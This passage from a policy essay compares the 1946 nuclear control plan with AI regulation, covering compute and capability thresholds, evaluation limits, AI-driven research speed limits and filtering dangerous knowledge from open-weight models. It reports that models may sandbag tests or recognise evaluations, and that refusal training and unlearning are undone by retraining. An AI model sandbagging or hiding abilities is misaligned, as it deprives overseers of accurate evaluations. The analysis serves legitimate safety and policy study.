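which is less than a tenth of the European line. The imitation will usually be weaker than the original, but it may inherit much of what the original's developer paid for. The EU's count is broader than California's here, because it includes compute spent on generating training data, though a developer who buys the answers from another company may not know how much that was.

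New York's legislators saw this problem. The RAISE Act as they passed it also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. At $2 per H100 hour, that would buy about 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The imitation in the example would cost about $1.25 million, so the bill would still not cover it. Compute prices also fall. At $2 per hour, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $139 million, which is above the bill's main limit of $100 million. If the hourly price halved, the same run would cost $69 million and the bill would no longer cover the model.

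A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP counts the same legally whether it takes place in one building or twenty, but splitting it up makes it harder to check. If a developer divides 100,000 H100s among twenty sites, each draws only about 6 megawatts and has a twentieth of the capacity that Biden's order made companies report. That order applied to machines in a single data centre, so it would have missed all twenty. The export rule of November 2026 is better here. Morrison Foerster says the 12 million TPP can be spread across "linked data centers", which share work over a network as if they were one facility, though an inspector would still have to find out that the links exist.

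### A data centre that can change its job

The Board's 1946 "subtle alterations" test has an awkward result for data centres, because it can class one as dangerous even if nobody has ever trained a model there. The operator of a data centre whose 100,000 H100s spend all day answering customers' questions could train a new model by stopping some or all of that work and loading different software. The building, chips and power supply would stay the same. If the links between the chips are fast enough, the conversion might take days, whereas converting a safe power reactor would have taken years.

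A regulator who accepted that conclusion would have to classify most of the AI industry's largest data centres as dangerous, along with the harmless services they provide. The alternative is to make the alteration difficult, as the Board proposed to do by building fixed iron or lead parts into its power reactors. The nearest equivalent in a data centre is probably the network. Training a large model requires all the chips to combine their corrections to the weights repeatedly, while a small group of chips can answer a question by itself. An owner who wanted only to run models could install fast links within each group and slow ones between groups.

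The corrections that chips exchange while training a model with 400 billion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, which carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, one exchange takes 64 seconds. A normal training run needs so many exchanges that this delay would make it impractical. But in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained small language models with a method in which groups of chips exchanged corrections 500 times less often, with little loss of quality. If that worked equally well for the large model, the average delay per step would fall to about 0.13 seconds, and the slow network would hinder training but not prevent it.

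Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. Most of its compute goes into having the model attempt tasks, which is inference. A data centre built only to run models could do that part of a training run based elsewhere, and its owner could truthfully report that it only runs models.

The export rule deals with switching by law instead of by engineering. Morrison Foerster notes that it also applies when a data centre changes its use after the original export, even if whoever now has the chips took no part in the sale. Enforcing it, however, requires someone to learn of the change. Someone would also have to monitor compliance with a rule on how a data centre divides its work. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions one such idea, a limit on the percentage of compute that a company may use for research and development.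 A 20 percent limit would slow a large training run but not prevent it. The owner of 100,000 H100s could use 20,000 of them and reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 145 days instead of 29.

To enforce such a limit, inspectors would need records from inside the company developing the AI. Some of these may become available, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. That would be a workable basis for a rule among cooperating companies, but a rule between hostile states would require the kind of access that the Soviet Union refused in 1946.

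### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these problems. They want an easy way to decide which few models deserve a closer look, and they do not claim that a model becomes dangerous at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They can reasonably ask what else a legislature could have used. Before a training run starts, no one can test the model, but the developer knows roughly how much compute the run will take. An outsider can check that figure against the company's purchase records and electricity bills.

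When California revises its AI law, section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code requires the state's Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether people outside the company can verify the answer. A line based on compute does well on all three criteria, and most alternatives fail at least one. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a think tank generally wary of regulation, describes the lines at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million as clear and narrow for now, although it says the definition could be better.

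The value of a compute threshold depends on how many dangerous models it misses. Suppose that developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and that the threshold picks out 20 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Regulators avoid 980 examinations but miss two dangerous models. If better methods and distillation put six of 10 dangerous models below the threshold the next year, regulators will find only four in their 20 examinations and may conclude that AI has become safer.

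The European law has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. A developer above the line can also argue that its model is not dangerous, so the number is a presumption that officials can correct in either direction. SB 53 does not let officials make such corrections. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators removed provisions covering models below the compute line and one letting the Attorney General adjust the definition. The Department of Technology reviews the definition every year but can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. At the sixfold rate, each year of delay makes the line six times too high for any fixed level of ability.

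How much a badly placed line matters depends on what crossing it triggers. If developers above the line only have to publish a report, a mistake causes needless paperwork or leaves the public without a document it should have had. AEI regards mandatory transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Board's line in 1946 decided whether a state could own a plant at all, so a mistake could have closed an industry or allowed a country to arm itself. A rough number may be good enough for deciding who must report, but not for deciding what a state may own.

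Politicians are now moving towards rules that can stop a model or a training run. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, released by the Governor of California on 18 November 2026, announced recommendations for standards that would bind all AI companies, a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Some draft treaties would forbid large training runs outright. Such rules need a better reason to stop a particular model than the number of operations used to train it, so regulators have to know what the model can do.

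## Sorting by capability and by field of research

A capability threshold applies a rule to a model once tests show it can do a particular dangerous thing. It avoids the main fault of a compute threshold, since a model that can break into a power company's network is just as dangerous if its developer trained it with a tenth of the usual computation.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are policies of this kind. All three set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies also set them for cyberattacks.

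The companies wrote these rules and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government require some of this testing, covering risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

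### From an ability to a safeguard

OpenAI applies such a rule to hacking by first defining levels of ability. In the April 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if, given suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

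OpenAI's staff then test the model. For earlier models they used exercises such as finding flaws in software and breaking into a simulated company network. An internal group reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether the model has reached the level.

Under the 2025 version, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to release Astra broadly but to limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

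OpenAI therefore divided Astra's abilities and chose who could use the dangerous ones, rather than listing the whole model as dangerous. This meant judging customers, which the 1946 Board had wanted to avoid. Such judgement is practical for a company that runs the model on its own computers and can close an account. It would not work for an open-weight model, because OpenAI could not control who used a downloaded copy.

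### The European power to designate

The European Union's AI Act gives a similar decision to a public authority, the European Commission, which can designate a model below the compute line on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the law lists what officials should consider, including the model's size, its test results, how autonomously it can act and how many people use it. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

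A designation has less specific consequences than OpenAI's threshold. A designated developer takes on the same duties as a developer above the compute threshold, whether officials are worried about pathogens or hacking.

The law's standard also changes as the industry advances, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a small model in 2028 could do everything the best model could do in 2026, it would be just as useful to a criminal as the 2026 model was. But it would no longer be close to the most advanced, so the Commission would need other grounds to designate it. A company policy that names a fixed ability does not have this problem.

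### What a test can miss

The main weakness of a capability threshold is that evaluators can only record what they got the model to do. Someone else may get it to do more with better instructions, better software or more attempts.

Suppose a model fails all 60 attempts at a hacking task. If its real chance of success were 5 percent per attempt, it would still fail all 60 with a probability of

0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 4.6 percent,

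so the evaluators can't comfortably rule out a rate of 5 percent. An attacker who then made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99 percent.

Failed attempts at hacking often take little time or effort, so this worry is realistic for hacking. It is less realistic for making a pathogen, where each attempt takes months in a laboratory.

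An owner can also change the model by fine-tuning it on examples of the task or connecting it to specialised tools. The Board faced this problem with reactors, so it asked what a plant could do after "subtle alterations". An engineer in 1946 could work out from the drawings what would happen if someone replaced the iron in a reactor with uranium. AI evaluators have no comparable theory, so they have to make the alterations and see what happens, and they can't try a method that nobody has invented yet. Google DeepMind allows for some of this by designing tests that should raise an alarm before a model reaches a critical level, but the size of that margin rests on a guess about future methods.

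Unlike a reactor, which gives the same readings whether or not anyone is inspecting it, a model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic argues in its August report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The limits it lists for that argument include the possibilities that the hidden abilities are stronger than it believes, that abilities change suddenly as models grow, and that models recognise tests more often than its staff think.

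METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this part of Anthropic's case in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

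This is an uncomfortable position for a company that relies on thresholds. If limited ability is the main reason to feel safe, the case for safety weakens with every improvement in the models. It also weakens if the tests have understated what the models can already do. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The review is therefore good evidence about the strength of Anthropic's reasoning, but not an independent measurement of the models.

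### Testing comes late

A ban on mining would have caught a bomb programme while most of the work was still to come. Evaluators can test an AI model only after its developer has at least partly trained it. By the time they have a clear result, a thief could already copy the weights, and the developer's staff may be using the model every day.

Developers can estimate a model's abilities by testing unfinished versions or extrapolating from smaller models, but both methods would fail if abilities changed suddenly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. In *AI*, a commentary on the proposal, Parekh (2026) adds that government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Amodei also wants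 the law to set capability thresholds beyond which a model could not be trained or used unless its safety and security had kept up with its abilities.

This would bring the decision forward, but an assessment before training is a forecast. The assessors would know the planned compute, the training methods and the previous model's abilities, and would have to guess the rest. A regulator would probably still need compute as a first filter, with capability tests to decide how to handle the models it selects.

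### Narrow and general systems

Some proposals sort AI by the kind of system instead of by a list of dangerous abilities. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, suggests judging a system on its autonomy (how far it can act without supervision), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He is most worried about systems that are strong in all three. Under his proposal, developers could keep building systems that are strong in only one or two, with stricter rules for two than for one.

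| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High in its field |
| Chatbot that answers questions | Low | High | High |
| Coding agent that works alone for hours | High | High in practice | High |

The protein model is the easiest case. It has learned from protein data, so it can't plan a project or write an email, whatever its instructions. In terms of loss of control, it is about as close as AI comes to the tracer laboratory of 1946, which was safe whatever its director intended. But a related model that designs new proteins might help to design a vaccine or a toxin, and Aguirre's three properties are the same in both cases. A rule against harmful purposes, like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, is better suited to preventing that kind of misuse.

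The chatbot is strong in two of the three properties, and the coding agent is strong in all three, although its seller may describe it as a tool for one job. The agent is more general than its name suggests because anyone who can write and run programs can do most of what people do on a computer.

But the chatbot and the agent may share the same weights. A programmer can then turn the chatbot into the agent with a fairly short program that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and asks for the next step. The Board thought a state would need two or three years to convert a safe power reactor into a source of bombs, while converting a chatbot into an agent might take an afternoon. A company that hosts the chatbot can watch for this conversion, but nobody can prevent it once the weights are public.

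Generality is harder to add to a finished model than autonomy. The owner of a protein model would have to train what amounts to a new model, on a huge amount of other data, to turn it into a general assistant. A regulator who wanted a lasting division between systems would therefore do better to base it on generality than on autonomy. But that division would subject ordinary chatbots to control, along with most current uses of AI.

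### Codebreaking as a field of research

The 1946 list contained one field of research, atomic explosives, and the Board reserved it for the Authority instead of banning it. In 2026, AI companies had to decide what to do about cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a new digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

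The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomed the timing. The internet is moving from older algorithms to "post-quantum" ones, which are based on different mathematical problems. If AI can find flaws in the new ones, it is best to know before everyone depends on them.

The companies treated their next findings differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies have reported the flaws to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards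 to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The field of research was the same in July and December, and the main difference was that people already relied on the algorithms in the December case. A researcher who works on atomic explosives knows beforehand that the results will be dangerous, whereas one who attacks a cipher may find nothing, a harmless improvement or a way to read other people's messages. A rule that controlled all cryptanalysis would therefore cover much useful checking, since cryptographers trust an algorithm because many people have tried and failed to break it.

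These findings also show that testing for a dangerous capability can produce a dangerous result. The companies made these discoveries while testing unreleased models, which they say they do to learn what a model can do before release. But the most convincing way to find out whether a model can break a cipher is to have it break one, and the evaluators then have the dangerous result even if the company never releases the model.

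Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, objects to slowing this research. As Anthropic and OpenAI summarise her argument, slower legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a strong argument against a ban, and close to the Board's view of explosives research. It is weaker against temporary secrecy, because keeping a method private gives defenders time even if a rival will eventually find it. Goldwasser favours careful disclosure. The two companies have chosen to continue the research and keep the results secret. This helps only until someone else makes the same discoveries, and the companies acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs".

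Secrecy makes the findings hard for outsiders to judge. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green explains that a complete attack is easy to check, because anyone can run the code to see whether it recovers the secret keys. A modest improvement on an existing attack is harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement. A company could demonstrate a complete attack by breaking a key that a sceptic chose, without revealing the method. For the December findings, outsiders do not know which algorithm to choose a key for.

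American officials have added to the confusion. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). The companies have not said whether their findings affect elliptic-curve mathematics, which the signatures that protect Bitcoin depend on. Some of the best public evidence that the flaws are serious is that the companies have brought forward their own systems' move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

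The Board wanted an international body to be the only organisation with the dangerous knowledge. Two companies and one government now hold roughly that position. Under the 1946 plan, other countries would have helped run the international body, whereas a bank in Brazil or India today has to take the American advice on trust.

### AI that builds its successors

Another field of research, AI development, may be dangerous when AI itself carries it out. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments for the next model. If AI took over the whole process, each model could build a better one. People in the industry call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. Amodei does not think current models can build their successors without human help, but he expects that models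 could do so in the near future.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal "speed limit" that would require a company that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve the next one. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026), the wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend it. For now, Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait, which it may lengthen.

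Using AI to do AI research meets the conditions for a 1946-style dangerous class better than most AI research does. A runaway cycle of AI improving AI can't happen without it. Hospitals, schools and most software companies don't need to do it, and they could keep using existing models if it stopped. But it is hard to detect, because it uses the same chips and weights as ordinary work.

A simple example shows what a wait would do. Say that a company trains a new model every 120 days and that each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. If the company waits *w* days before using the new model, then over the next 120 days it does as much research as it would have done at the old speed in

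*w* + 1.5 × (120 − *w*) days.

| Wait | Research in 120 days, in days at the old speed | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | No limit from the rule |
| 14 days | 173 | 26 |
| 60 days | 150 | 6 |
| 90 days | 135 | 4 |

At this pace, Anthropic would lose about 4 percent of its research to its 14-day wait and 25 percent to a 90-day wait. The last column, which matters more if the process speeds up, assumes that training takes no time and only the wait separates one generation from the next. Even then, a company with a 90-day wait could go through only about four generations a year. The wait would therefore have little effect at first but would firmly limit the number of generations in the situation that Amodei fears. A single generation might still bring a very large jump, though.

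Much depends on what counts as "significantly more capable". A company could train five models in a row, each 5 percent better than the last on some agreed scale, and argue that none was a significant advance. But the fifth would be about 28 percent better than the model that preceded the series. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

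An exemption in Anthropic's own 14-day wait is harder to police. Staff may still use the new model for safety and security research during the wait, as Parekh explains. The rule therefore depends partly on the purpose of the research, and an evaluator who finds the model running experiments has to decide what they are for. Safety research also overlaps with research that improves models. Training by human feedback, for example, grew partly out of safety research and also made chatbots far more useful. A ban on all research with the new model would be much easier to check, since any research use would break it, but safety staff would lose their best tool just when they needed to study the model.

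The wait is also useful only if people can find and fix serious faults during it. Amodei believes that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk are another reason to question whether the wait would help, since longer testing with the same methods may miss the same faults.

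A company that waits alone gives up part of its lead. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the gap between the 14-day wait Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of commercial pressure. But Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which probably slows the company more than the wait does. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Amodei calls that delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He opposes a general pause and wants the waiting rule to bind every company at or near the frontier.

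### Measuring how much AI speeds up research

Anthropic has a capability threshold for this activity too. A model or the company as a whole reaches it when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company's attempts to apply the threshold in 2026 show that it is hard to measure.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR's staff judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February case that the risk from automated research was very low. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but less than double. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also found an overall figure above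 two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

No one can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning.

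After receiving internal data from Anthropic for about 11 weeks and interviewing employees, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). This does not quite show that AI had doubled the pace, because more staff or more chips could account for part of the increase.

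Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with a document from the day before, in which Anthropic said it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the document is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

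Basing the decision on a forecast was sensible, because a company that waits for proof that AI has doubled its pace will get the warning late. But the threshold then no longer depends on a test anyone else can repeat. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Rival governments would have the same objection to foreign inspectors, since anyone who learned enough to confirm how AI was speeding up a country's research would also learn a good deal about how to do it.

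## Removing dangerous capabilities from released models

Unlike OpenAI with Astra, a developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose who uses the model, so any lasting safeguard has to be in the weights. Some developers therefore try to keep dangerous abilities out of the models they publish, much as the Board of 1946 hoped to distribute denatured fuel.

### What Moonshot left out

In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot tried to remove a dangerous capability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during the extra training. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It left both out of the training for the version it planned to release, but kept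 the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect against a version trained without the cuts. Its test asks a model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 percent |
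| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5 percent |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points. Without them, the extra training would have raised it by 57.2 points, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the gain. An attacker could make up some of the difference by trying more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the released model would succeed about 43 percent of the time on each attempt, and in five attempts it would solve

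1 − 0.575<sup>5</sup> ≈ 94 percent

of the tasks, more than the uncut version solves in three. In practice some tasks are probably beyond the released model however often it tries, so extra attempts would help less than this.

A government test also found a released model to be very capable at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the two models on simulated computer networks. The released Kimi model did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network.

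The cuts did so little partly because Moonshot started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and probably also because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can repair a program already has much of the understanding needed to break it. Removing much more of the hacking skill might have damaged the coding skill that makes the model worth using. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on a demanding test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2.

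According to Maier, Moonshot wanted only to keep open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The cuts also put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's open model on Moonshot's test, so its release added little to what an attacker could already download. But one careful developer can do little to reduce what attackers can get while a rival publishes something stronger.

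### Refusing, unlearning and never learning

Developers most often train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding it when it declines, but the model still has the ability to carry them out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, says this kind of training is often a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. Safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of two leading open-weight models.

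In unlearning, developers train a finished model to do badly on a dangerous subject while keeping its other answers the same. One version, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when the subject comes up. These methods can work well against someone who only asks questions, but much less well against someone who retrains the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps of retraining (rounds of adjustments to the weights) or fewer can consistently undo existing techniques.

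Developers filter the training data before training a model, finding text on the dangerous subject and leaving it out. An attacker then has to teach the model that subject instead of recovering knowledge it already has. Only whoever trains the model can do this filtering, and it can't help with a model that is already public.

### Evidence from biology and medicine

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of them, they first removed material related to biological threats. A program searched the text for suspicious terms. In the stricter version, the team dropped every document containing at least two of these terms, which was between 8 and 9 percent of the main training text. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. That review used less than 1 percent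 as much compute as the training.

The team then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Guessing was too easy on the original test, where always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a harder version, which showed the model one answer at a time, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

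Filtering held up far better than unlearning when the team tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times what the unlearning methods could withstand. Even retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. A company that retrains an open model on its own documents could therefore remove an unlearning safeguard by accident.

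Filtering has a different weakness. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination the team tested stopped every attack.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried a filter that hides only the dangerous words in a document. If a long history of a war includes two sentences on how to culture a germ, a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or remove the entire history. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

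The largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Dropping whole documents was less effective, and the resulting model matched an unfiltered one trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. These comparisons measure how little the models learned, not how hard it would be to teach them later. The filtered models scored about as badly as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They were also ten times as resistant to hostile retraining as models treated with a leading unlearning method. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, despite the worry that a model ignorant of a subject may not recognise the requests it should refuse.

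These results are strong for factual knowledge, but the models were small. By the usual formula, each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to train, roughly 1/440 of the European threshold. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as each of them. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but a much larger model may be able to work out some of the missing facts from the chemistry and biology left in its training data. The tests also measure only whether a model knows certain facts, and making a weapon takes much more than that.

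The experiments and Moonshot's result suggest that filtering works best when the danger lies in specialised knowledge that most users never need. Moonshot applied its filter late in training, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others. Still, a filter probably couldn't remove hacking skills from a good programming model as neatly as it removes virology from a general one.

### How far open models trail closed ones

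Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general index of ability and the day its weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, so the gap has not steadily narrowed. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

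The gap in hacking ability seems to be somewhat longer. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its December test suggests that the gap has stayed roughly the same while open models have improved. Copying may be one reason the gap is short. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

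If the gap of four to seven months also applied to Astra, which OpenAI classed as Critical for hacking on 1 September, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps. Still, a company's access controls may delay wider access to such abilities by only a few months. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models.

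A sufficiently effective filter could lengthen that period, but Moonshot's did not lengthen it much. K3's weights came out in July, so the 57.2 points that the extra training would have added took about three months. At that rate, the 9.5 points that the filter removed amount to a delay of roughly two weeks. Scores usually rise more slowly near the top of a test, so the real delay may be longer, though probably not by enough to change a defender's plans.

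### The case for publishing weights

Many uses of open models would be difficult or impossible with closed ones. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. AISI, which warns about the risks of open models, also lists their benefits: users can adapt the model, build on a version that its maker cannot change or withdraw, and do safety research that requires access to the weights. Open models are also often much cheaper, which helps both defenders and attackers. AISI estimated that one long hacking exercise cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

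Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives some examples. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

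Speech recognition and leaf diagnosis don't require a model that can attack the Linux kernel, so a rule aimed only at the most capable general models wouldn't affect them. Moonshot's argument about security is harder to answer. Moonshot wants teams that maintain old, rarely reviewed software to have a strong model for finding flaws. A filter that removes hacking skill would also make the model less useful to those teams, and they may not be able to afford a closed model or get on a company's list of trusted testers.

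There is also a political argument for releasing model weights. A government that builds its public services on an American company's closed model depends on that company and on the US government, and having its own copy of the weights removes that dependence. Some countries had similar doubts in the 1970s about relying on foreign nuclear fuel.

### Compared with denatured fuel

The Board of 1946 expected denatured material to work as fuel with "no essential loss", and biological filtering comes close to that standard for unrelated subjects. The loss falls on people who work near the dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford's model would be useless to a nurse, and a model without virology would serve a vaccine researcher poorly. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could keep the missing knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted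 users. The developer of an open model can't enforce this restriction, because users can connect the model to any database.

Filtering also differs from denaturing in that it leaves material out of the training text, whereas the Authority would have mixed something into the fuel. O'Brien and colleagues tried an approach closer to denaturing by adding false documents about biological threats to the training text. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on such documents often increased the filtered models' scores on the test.

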